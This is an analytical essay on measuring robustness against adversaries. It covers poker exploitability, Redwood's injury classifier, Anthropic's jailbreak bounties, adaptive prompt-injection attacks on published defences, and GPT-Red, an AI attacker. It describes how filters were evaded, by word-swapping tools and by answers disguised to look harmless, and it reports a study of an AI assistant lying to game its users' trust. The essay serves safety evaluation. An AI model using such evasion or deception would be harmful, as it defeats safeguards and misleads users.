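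The hand-written rule is some evidence against extending Taran's prediction from champions to people in general, since it exploits a human weakness and anybody could apply it. But the stakes were tiny. Each reward was worth one cent, and under this rule the least biased people earned only about three cents more than the others.

### Images that fool people and machines

Experiments with images allow a more direct comparison. An attacker can often make a neural network misidentify a picture by changing its pixels slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave ten networks an extra layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then computed changes that misled the networks. They showed the altered pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two answers, such as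 cat and dog.

The attack succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that had not been used to design it. People also made more mistakes, but the effect was much smaller. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same experiment and estimate that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with pictures that had the same changes applied upside down. When they gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, errors still rose from 8.9% to 13.5%. Some of that increase may be because the changes hid useful details.

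Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much fainter changes, as small as 2 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They showed people two altered versions of one picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example, even when the picture showed something else. In one experiment, 389 people picked the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time at the faintest setting, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to design the changes picked it 85.3% of the time. Measured from 50%, the effect on the network was roughly 18 times as large.

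Even small effects like these are open to dispute. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and that the agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for details such as the choice of pictures and answer options.

Human vision may be less robust than these attacks suggest. Nobody can search a brain for weaknesses as they can search a network, so researchers designed every one of these attacks on machines and then tried it on people. An attack designed for one target can understate another's weakness, as Leela Zero's losses to Pelrine showed. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether people with unlimited time resist such attacks or are vulnerable to different ones.

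### A chess engine trained for human opponents

The best recent evidence about skilled people comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Volunteers run versions of it that give human opponents a head start by starting without one or more pieces. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training a network on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. The imitating engine served much the same purpose as Dezfouli and colleagues' model of human choices. The trained network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws.

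On 29 November 2025, Leela played without a rook against strong players at a chess club in Jerusalem. Each opponent had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and could win prize money. Leela played up to 12 of them at once, moving as fast as it would in a game lasting a few minutes. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by Leela Chess Zero, reports that it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, well below grandmaster level. In earlier fast games, also without a rook, Leela had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

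A player with an extra rook should win, so Leela's results depended on human mistakes. In Jerusalem, where another engine scored the players' accuracy, nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some people lost with scores of 90% to 92%. But unlike the ring attacker, Leela is far stronger than any person at ordinary play.

The chess results therefore fit Taran's prediction but don't really test it, because nobody has tried to train a weak adversary against a simulated grandmaster. It is also unclear how much Leela learned about people. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum post, networks trained for specific handicaps were much stronger than the general engine using a setting meant for odds games. Some of that gain could come from learning to play well a piece down against any opponent.

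### Learning, copying and variety

People can change their play during a contest, which a fixed KataGo network can't do. In March 2026 the Leela volunteers offered $300 to the first titled player who finished ahead over 30 consecutive fast games against a version that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters never came close to an even score. Jeffery Xiong had a losing record on his first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). He said many earlier games against another version had helped.

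People can also stop trusting somebody who misleads them. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played a 25-round trivia game with an AI assistant. The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds, then used a model of the team's trust to decide when to lie. When it lied, it backed the answer of the team's most accurate member so far, if that answer was wrong. The attack lowered the teams' scores, but the students gave the assistant's answers less weight as its errors accumulated.

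Learning doesn't always protect people, though. Under Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' rule, participants' bias grew through most of the session. They never saw the rewards they had missed, whereas Xiong knew the score after every game. People probably need some sign that they are losing before they can learn to counter the adversary.

An attacker also cannot copy a person. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it in private for months, but an attack on people has to be developed against a model of them, and it is somewhat less effective against real people. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary got simulated people to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people. The adversary was also tuned to human habits. It got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, while an adversary trained for that algorithm reached 73.4%.

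Variety matters most when an attacker has many targets. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on any one target, and somebody tries it on 1,000. If the targets are people who respond independently, about ten will fall for it. If they are identical copies of one program, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that they all do. An attacker who finds a flaw in one copy can use it against every other copy until the developer releases a fix and people install it.

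This contrast is a matter of degree. Separately trained Go programs shared the ring weakness, and one hand-written rule biased the choices of a large group of strangers. Veerabadran and colleagues also note that an effect too weak to matter for one person can be reliable across a population.

### How far the objection succeeds

The fairness objection largely succeeds for capability claims. A system's defeat by a trained adversary doesn't show that people are better at the task. People are also vulnerable to adversaries trained on models of them, and no human champion has faced an adversary trained on a copy of that champion. Requiring a "superhuman" system to withstand such an adversary sets a standard that no person has been shown to meet.

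The objection doesn't excuse mistakes that ordinary people would avoid. Testers can look for these mistakes without copying anybody, by showing people the position where the system went wrong and asking them for a move, much as in Tseng and colleagues' definition of human robustness. That comparison is fair because the person and the program face the same problem.

The objection mostly fails for robustness claims, which are about the attackers a system will actually face. Attackers can copy KataGo, and it is no harder to beat just because Carlsen might also lose if somebody could copy him.

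The comparison with people becomes relevant again when somebody claims that a system is more robust than the person it would replace. A tester should then attack each in the ways that real attackers could, even though the conditions are unequal, because the system and the person would have to work under those conditions. If a program's weights are public, attackers could practice privately for months against an exact copy. They couldn't copy a person, but they could use flattery, false trust and hidden patterns.

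## Poker programs measured against their worst opponent

What is known about KataGo's weaknesses comes from attackers that people chose to train. In some forms of poker, researchers can instead calculate how much the best possible opponent would win. That figure is an upper limit for any opponent who follows the rules, with or without a computer, so testers don't have to decide which people to invite or which tools to allow.

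The usual test game is heads-up Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear in three stages, with a round of betting before each stage and another at the end. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. Bet sizes are fixed in limit hold'em, while players in no-limit hold'em can bet up to all their remaining chips. Every hand begins with two compulsory bets, the big blind and a small blind worth half as much.

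Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. A player who folds every hand loses the big blind half the time and the small blind the other half, an average of 750 mbb.

Poker also suits this kind of measurement because researchers can tell a small weakness from a disastrous one by how many chips per hand the program loses through it. In chess, by contrast, a program with a single losing line is already maximally exploitable.

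### Limit hold'em

Limit hold'em has about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that they had essentially solved the game.

The program learned by playing against itself. For each action at every decision point, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than its actual play. It chose actions with more regret more often. It reset negative totals to zero, so an action that had looked bad came back into use as soon as it did well. In a two-player zero-sum game, this kind of learning approaches perfect play. The program went through the whole game 1,579 times, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers.

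The researchers then calculated the best response to the finished strategy. That response wins 0.986 mbb per hand, or about a cent when the big blind is $10.

They call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play could not reliably reveal so small a weakness. Suppose a perfect attacker plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That makes

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands.

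At 0.986 mbb per hand, the attacker should win about 60,500 big blinds over 70 years of flawless play. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the total over n hands has a standard deviation of 5√n, or about 39,200 here. The expected winnings are therefore 1.54 standard deviations above zero, short of the 1.64 needed for 95% confidence, and the attacker would still have about a 6% chance of being behind.

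Using a human lifetime of play as the limit is only a convention. A computer could play ten times as many hands, which would put the attacker's expected winnings 4.9 standard deviations above zero. The bound of 0.986 mbb would still hold, even for an attacker with a complete copy of the strategy, unlimited computing power and live help.

A strategy that is hard to exploit can win less than it could from a weak opponent. Timbers and colleagues found that a nearly perfect program for Leduc poker, a game with six cards, won only 30% as much against a weak learning program as a best response would have. Choosing rock, paper or scissors at random has the same drawback against somebody who always plays rock.

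### No-limit programs that folding would have beaten

No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The best programs of the mid-2010s therefore solved a simplified game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they matched the real situation to the nearest one in the simplified game. Researchers could rank the programs only by playing them against each other, and in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the margin in each match among the top three was less than 24 milli-big-blinds (mbb).

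Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, attacked four no-limit poker programs with a simple search called local best response. The search needs gray-box access because it must query what the program would do with any hand. It starts by treating every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the search raises the probability of the hands with which the program would usually take that action.

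The search then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead and pretending that nobody will bet again. When there is no bet to match, a bet of size a is worth

U(a) = fP + (1 − f)[w(P + a) − (1 − w)a].

Here P is the pot, f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the attacker's chance of winning if the program doesn't fold. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the attacker considers betting 10 more with a weak hand. If the program folds 60% of the time and the attacker wins 20% of the other hands, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 big blinds. If the attacker has a 30% chance of winning without a bet, checking is worth only 3 big blinds, so the search selects the bluff.

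The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb per hand, first when it could only fold or call and then under the most successful settings.

| Program | Fold and call only | Most successful settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Even allowing for luck in the sample, every program lost more than 3,180 mbb against its worst opponent, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The attacker won thousands of mbb even with bet sizes that the programs had prepared for, which means that much of the loss came from treating different hands as identical.

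Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but the search won less from Act1 than from Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable of the four programs, but the true order could be different because the search may have missed more of Act1's weaknesses than of Slumbot's.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Let u(β, π) be what an opponent β wins on average from a strategy π, and let v be the value of the game. For any particular attacker β₀,

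exploitability = max u(β, π) − v ≥ u(β₀, π) − v,

where the maximum runs over every possible opponent. An attacker's winnings are therefore a lower bound, as they were in the Go attacks. To get an upper bound, a tester has to rule out every better attacker, which is what the exact calculation for limit hold'em does.

Small changes to an attack can greatly change the lower bound. When Lisý and Bowling let the search use 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won 574 mbb from Hyperborean 2014. When they made it check and call until the third round, it won 4,675 mbb, because it no longer bet before it had enough information about the program's hand. A tester who tried only the first version might have concluded that Hyperborean played better than someone who always folds.

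They also tested a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all of a player's chips. The search lost 536 mbb when it used only those bets. A full best response with the same bets wins 90 mbb, so the program was exploitable, but the search failed to exploit it. With 56 bet sizes, the search won 2,403 mbb.

The local search relies on rules of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues wanted a method for almost any two-player zero-sum game, so they replaced those rules with a neural network that learns while playing against the frozen target. In small games, where they could also compute the target's exploitability exactly, the trained attackers found between 86% and 97% of it.

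In a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, the trained attacker and the local search each played against crude strategies whose exploitability is known. Against a player who always calls, the trained attacker found 69% of the weakness and the local search found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the figures were 99% and 65%. Each method missed about a third of an obvious weakness that the other found almost completely, so it is worth trying several attacks and keeping the highest result.

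The chess test failed more badly. The attacker learned to beat an early version of a chess program but could not beat later ones, probably because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues later avoided this problem in Go by starting their attacker against weak versions of KataGo. Yet the target chess program was weak by computer standards and, even with search, could not beat the engine Stockfish above level 5. At a higher level, Stockfish, which anyone can download, would have been a more dangerous opponent than the trained attacker.

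Exact computation, where it is possible, is also much faster than training an attacker. In Leduc poker it takes 30 millionths of a second, while training an attacker takes 150 seconds, or 5 million times as long.

### Libratus and four professionals

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* makes a claim about performance against people, not against every possible opponent. In January 2017 their program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all professional specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em. The players shared $200,000 according to how well they did. Libratus beat all four, winning by an average of 147 mbb per hand.

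If the hands were independent, equal players would produce a result this extreme with a probability of about 0.0002. That implies a 95% range of roughly 70 to 225 mbb for the true margin. Brown and Sandholm offer the probability only as a guide because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin is large enough that luck is very unlikely to explain it.

The players received records of their hands every night and looked for weaknesses together. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that they lacked the statistics displays they normally use online, so they had help preparing but not while playing. McAulay said that without those statistics they couldn't tell during play whether Libratus had really changed its behaviour.

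After six days the human players had almost drawn level with Libratus. They then began reraising nearly every hand, using a bet size that Libratus seemed to handle badly, and lost heavily. Brown, whom Pempus interviewed for *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*, thought they had mistaken noise for a weakness. This is plausible because the margin of error, about 78 mbb either way for the whole match, would be √20 times as large for one day's 6,000 hands. That is about 350 mbb, more than twice Libratus's winning margin.

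The players did find one real weakness, in how Libratus responded to certain opening bets. Libratus had prepared for opening bets of, for example, 2.5 and 3 big blinds, and it treated a bet of 2.75 as 3. Each night a program picked three bet sizes that the players used often and that were far from any Libratus had prepared for, and a supercomputer worked out responses to them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes Sandholm saying that this repaired Libratus's own strategy instead of targeting its opponents' mistakes.

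The professionals' preparation was much weaker than the attack on KataGo. They could study only the hands they had played and could not run Libratus themselves, and Libratus repaired some of the weaknesses they exploited. The match is strong evidence that Libratus was better than these specialists under these conditions, but it doesn't show how Libratus would have done against somebody with a copy of it and months to practise. Few people have been able to test this, because Brown and Sandholm withheld the code to protect commercial poker.

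When asked how far Libratus was from perfect play, Brown said nobody knew. He guessed that a perfect program would beat it by about 150 mbb, though the margin could be anywhere from 50 to 500. A best response would win at least as much as a perfect program, so if Brown's range was right, Libratus's exploitability was at least 50 mbb.

Brown and Sandholm did measure exploitability exactly in smaller games. In one of them, rounding an unexpected bet to the nearest prepared size left a program exploitable for 1,465 mbb. Calculating a new response to the actual bet reduced that to 119 mbb. Libratus used this second method in the later rounds, which is why the overnight repairs concentrated on early bets.

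These tests also showed that choosing methods by match results is risky. When a program recalculates its strategy partway through a hand, an "unsafe" method assumes that the opponent has played as expected so far, while a "safe" method protects against opponents who haven't. Programmers had avoided safe methods because they did worse in direct matches. In one of the smaller games, the unsafe method raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb, while the safe method lowered it to 10.

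### Measurements since 2025

Researchers can now measure exploitability exactly in larger games, though none close in size to no-limit hold'em. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that computes exact exploitability for five games with millions of distinct situations. The games include a dice game and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks. Each computation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

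The researchers used it to compare learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods designed for games with hidden information did no better than simple general-purpose ones, which many researchers had dismissed. They may have made this mistake partly because earlier papers often relied on matches between programs, where cycles like rock-paper-scissors are common and each team picked its own opponents.

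Game size still severely limits exact measurement of exploitability. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of the board game Hex with hidden moves, and computes exact exploitability on boards no larger than three by three. For heads-up hold'em, *NashPG* (2025) describes training a new attacker against each frozen version of a program. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) still uses Lisý and Bowling's local search for no-limit hold'em, and restricts the search to checking and calling in the first two rounds. The search takes about 12 processor-hours for each version of the program.

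Results from trained attackers are still as hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports attacks on Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers won about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly had probably become harder to exploit, but the attackers' winnings could also have fallen because its remaining weaknesses were harder for that kind of attacker to find.

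Other recent results compare systems with particular opponents. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) tested language models against a strong poker program, and the best of them, GPT-5.3, lost by about 160 mbb per hand after a correction for luck. In *Game Arena* (2026), ten language models played poker against each other. Grok 4 had one of the higher average winnings because it won heavily in a few pairings, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) bases its claim of superhuman play in a strategy game on first place in ten weekly rankings and on wins of 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest humans. Lisý had earlier helped show that strong results against known opponents can hide enormous weaknesses, and these results don't rule out such weaknesses in the new program.

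An exact worst-case figure would settle the matter, but few systems can have one. Calculating it requires listing every move, putting a value on every outcome, finding out what the system would do in every situation, and working through all of those situations. No-limit hold'em meets every condition except the last, since a computer that checked 10¹⁸ decision points a second would need about 10¹⁴² seconds to do so. Outside games, there is often no complete list of moves.

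Brown told Pempus that with more than two players, even a perfect strategy can lose money if the others work together, deliberately or not. Even in limit hold'em, the guarantee applies only to the game as the researchers defined it, so it doesn't cover an opponent who finds a way to see the program's cards.

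## Text filters attacked by people with and without tools

Testers can't calculate a text filter's worst case the way researchers did for limit hold'em, so they pay people to attack the filter and record how much effort each success takes. That effort depends on both the attackers' skill and their tools, and most tests vary the two together. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, separated them by having its contractors attack filters with and without a software tool.

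### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that continued stories. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated the next one. A classifier, a second network that sorts text into categories, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. Injuries included illness, death and anything else at least as bad as a cut or a bruise. If the score was too high, the language model generated another sentence.

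The researchers set the limit at a score of about 0.2%, which reduced the share of new sentences containing an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%. The filter hardly affected the quality of the writing, since readers preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time.

Those are average-case results for ordinary stories. Contractors who wrote their own passages easily fooled the first classifier. The researchers responded with adversarial training: they added attacks to the training data and retrained the classifier. The added data were 1,492 passages that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 paraphrases of such passages by the language model GPT-3, and 4,904 passages that contractors wrote with the tool.

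A contractor using the tool started with a passage that already described an injury and edited it, keeping the injury, until the classifier accepted it. The tool showed the classifier's current score and highlighted the words that affected it most. When the contractor clicked a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the score most. The highlighting required white-box access because it used the classifier's internal calculations.

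### Minutes per failure

Ziegler and colleagues measured robustness as the average time a contractor took to find a failure. They divided the total time spent attacking a classifier, including time spent on unsuccessful attempts, by the number of successes that other contractors confirmed. Each contractor attacked a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which one it was.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Ratio |
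|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.54 |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.69 |

Before adversarial training, the tool saved contractors 7 minutes per failure, and afterwards it saved them 18. But the number of extra failures they found per hour with the tool fell from 1.6 to 0.9, so whether it became more or less useful depends on the measure. Contractors worked roughly one and a half times as fast with the tool in both cases, and the difference between the two speedups is probably too small to be meaningful.

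If the researchers had tested the final classifier only without the tool, and real attackers had a similar tool, the published figure of 44 minutes would have been 69% too high. The estimated benefit of adversarial training would still have been nearly right, because the training multiplied the time by 2.2 without the tool and by 2 with it. The worst mistake would have been to test the first classifier with the tool and the final one without it, which would have made the training appear to multiply the time by 3.4.

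The average-case test didn't show the improvement from adversarial training. The classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories both before and after it.

An average time to failure also gives a rough idea of what an attacker could do with a particular budget. If successes arrive at a steady rate, one every m minutes on average, the chance of at least one success within t minutes is

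1 − e^(−t/m).

An attacker working for an hour against the final classifier would succeed about 74% of the time without the tool and 90% with it. This assumes a steady success rate, but real attackers learn as they go. The percentages also apply only to people about as skilled as the contractors.

An earlier, informal trial shows how misleading a small comparison can be. One contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in three and a half hours without it, which suggested that the tool made the work ten times as fast. But at 95% confidence, finding one failure in that time is compatible with a true average as short as 38 minutes per failure, so the tool may have only doubled the contractor's speed.

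### The researchers' reservations

In September 2022, the paper's first author, Daniel Ziegler, wrote under his online name, dmz, that the team's original announcement had been too positive and that the classifier was not robust (dmz, 2022, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*). A team member had used the tool to write a passage in which a character suffers a gruesome and unmistakable death, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Finding this failure took about 40 minutes.

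Most of the contractors' successes were much milder. The researchers had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which rewarded vague hints that a reader could easily miss. The 26-minute figure therefore mainly reflects borderline cases. dmz guesses that the tool helps much more with blatant failures, because the example above required several rounds of word replacement that would have been laborious by hand. If so, the ratios in the table understate how much the tool helps an attacker who wants blatant failures.

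It is also unclear what the classifier learned. Many contractors found a simple tactic and repeated it, and the team retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. dmz suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of these particular attacks. Similarly, Go programs learned to resist one version of the ring attack and then lost to a retrained attacker.

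### Anthropic's bug bounty

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, also states the robustness of its filters in terms of attackers' time. The filters defend against jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to provide information its developer wants it to withhold. Anthropic hopes the filters will let it safely release models that know enough to help somebody make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

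*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier that checks what the user writes and another that checks the model's answer as it appears. Both learned from examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

To test the filters, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To earn the full amount, a participant had to find one method that drew out answers to all ten forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. From usage logs and a survey, Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, none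 of which met the standard.

Participants could use AI tools, and some used other language models to develop their attacks. But Sharma and colleagues combine all participants' hours, so their results don't show how much the tools helped. They also told participants how the system worked and which answers had passed, and allowed one resubmission. A real attacker would usually have less information.

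Because no one succeeded, the test gives only a lower bound on the average time to find a universal jailbreak. If that average is m hours, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−T/m), which falls to 5% when m is about T/3. The result therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, an average below roughly 1,600 hours, assuming each participant's hour was equally likely to produce a jailbreak. That is a strong result for a filter, but this version was impractical because it refused about 44% of the ordinary requests people sent to Claude.

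The definition of success matters at least as much as the number of hours. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter definition because a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon.

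The filters are a weaker defence if attackers cooperate. The question with the fewest successful reports still had four, so the participants as a group answered all ten at the half-detail level. The best participant answered six questions, counting all of their reports, on the stricter test of matching an unprotected model's detail. The half-detail results may exaggerate the danger, because many of the higher-scoring answers passed the automatic grading through length or harmless technical detail.

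One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let a short stretch of text reach the user after the classifier had flagged it, so they didn't count it against the classifier. Excluding it makes sense for a claim about the classifier, but the error would have been as useful to an attacker as a flaw in the classifier.

### The public challenge and a newer version

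In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try a jailbreaking challenge of eight questions. The Decoder reported that within six days, after about 3,700 combined hours and 300,000 messages, one person had passed all eight levels, but nobody had found a universal jailbreak. By the end, four people had passed every level, and Anthropic acknowledges that the results included one universal jailbreak.

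This doesn't contradict the first exercise. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, a group working for 4,720 hours still has a 28% chance of finding none.

Anthropic has since changed the design, and its newer systems judge each answer together with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get around the older system by disguising answers to look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. Such disguises can leave the attacker with worse answers. Two attacks that used them cut a Claude model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

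The table shows what paid participants found in four successive systems. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets the system to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions at the half-detail level, so the count of these vulnerabilities includes some of the partial successes that Willison wanted to see. A universal jailbreak gets the system to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
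|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest version, and the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The system refuses only 0.05% of ordinary requests, so it is far more practical than the 2025 prototype. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but this only rules out an average discovery time below about 580 hours, a weaker bound than the first exercise gave.

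Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third system in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues also report that expert attackers working separately did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The robustness result therefore depended on who was attacking and how. The comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed, because the experts probably also had more skill and may have spent more time.

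### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues compared fixed attacks with automated search and human attackers. Their adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 published defences they tested. In the automated search, one language model proposed changes to an attack and another judged the results. For defences against prompt injection, they ran the search on simulated office tasks, such as handling messages and calendars, with up to 800 tries per task. An attack succeeded if the system carried out the attacker's instruction.

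The next table gives the share of tasks on which attacks succeeded against two language models, with one of five defences or with none. The first four defences are filters. The fifth, MELON, runs the system a second time without the user's request and looks for suspicious actions that appear in both runs.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
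|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time, even with no defence. A tester who relied on it would have given all five defences a perfect score, the same score as having no defence. PIGuard seems to offer some protection, but it also interferes with ordinary work. Gemini completed 74% of its normal tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard.

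The other kinds of defence did no better. Against defences that add instructions to the model's prompt, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while search-based attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

For the human test, Nasr and colleagues held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The competition and the automated test had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the automated search succeeded on 20 of them (69%). People as a group also needed fewer tries.

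The comparison favours the group, because many people attempted each combination and the search ran only once. If each person had a one-in-five chance of success, at least one of 20 people working independently would succeed 99% of the time. Of the only three people who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on about 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the evidence supports using many human attackers, but it doesn't show that a typical person beats automated search.

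The competition also shows why testers should be careful with success rates per attempt. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9.3% of submissions without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. This is probably because the two groups of submissions came from different mixtures of beginners, experts and people resubmitting attacks that already worked, rather than because the filter helped the attackers.

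### Measuring the error

Testing a system against attackers who lack their usual tools can make it look safer than it is. Testers can measure the error by randomly assigning similar attackers to work with or without the tool, giving both groups the same targets and definition of success, and comparing the average time to failure. For Redwood's tool and classifiers, the figure from unaided attackers was too high by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7. Another tool or a more serious kind of failure could give a very different factor, so this one can't be used as a general correction.

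The method takes many more hours for strong filters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tool that doubles the success rate, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 25 successes without the tool and 50 with it. Redwood's contractors could have found 25 failures in the final classifier in less than 20 hours without the tool. For Anthropic's newest version, at one high-risk vulnerability per 1,736 hours, each half of the test would take more than 43,000 hours. A faster option is to count smaller successes, such as a useful answer to a single forbidden question, and assume that the tool helps about as much with larger ones.

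Tools can also narrow what people try. Redwood's tool gave every contractor a passage to edit and ranked which words to change next, which made it easy to keep using one tactic. Instructions can have a similar effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods for attacking AI systems on an evaluator's behalf, and argue that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. In their 22,500 simulated attacks, instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and those with explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. This evidence is indirect because the attackers were language models and the results measure the attacks' success rather than their variety.

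A tester who gives every attacker the same tool could therefore find failures faster but miss whole kinds of failure. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the attacks their search produced, and people succeeded on all nine combinations where the search had failed. The tester can guard against this by leaving some attackers unaided and comparing the kinds of failure each group finds, as well as how quickly.

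## Language models attacked by other models

In a 2025 competition held by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group beat an automated search for prompt injections. Less than a year later, OpenAI had a language model that found far more successful injections than people did. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built this attacker.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

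GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was then OpenAI's best model. In each round of training, it attacks a defender, another language model working on a task such as searching the web or editing code. GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making the defender send simulated private data to an outsider. It can change only one thing the defender will read, such as a search result or an email. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times before submitting a final version.

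GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack works and stays within the rules. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing to do any work. Both models learn from the outcome. When the defender learns to resist one attack, GPT-Red's success rate falls until it finds another that works.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. The researchers therefore trained it against many defenders at once, each with different weaknesses.

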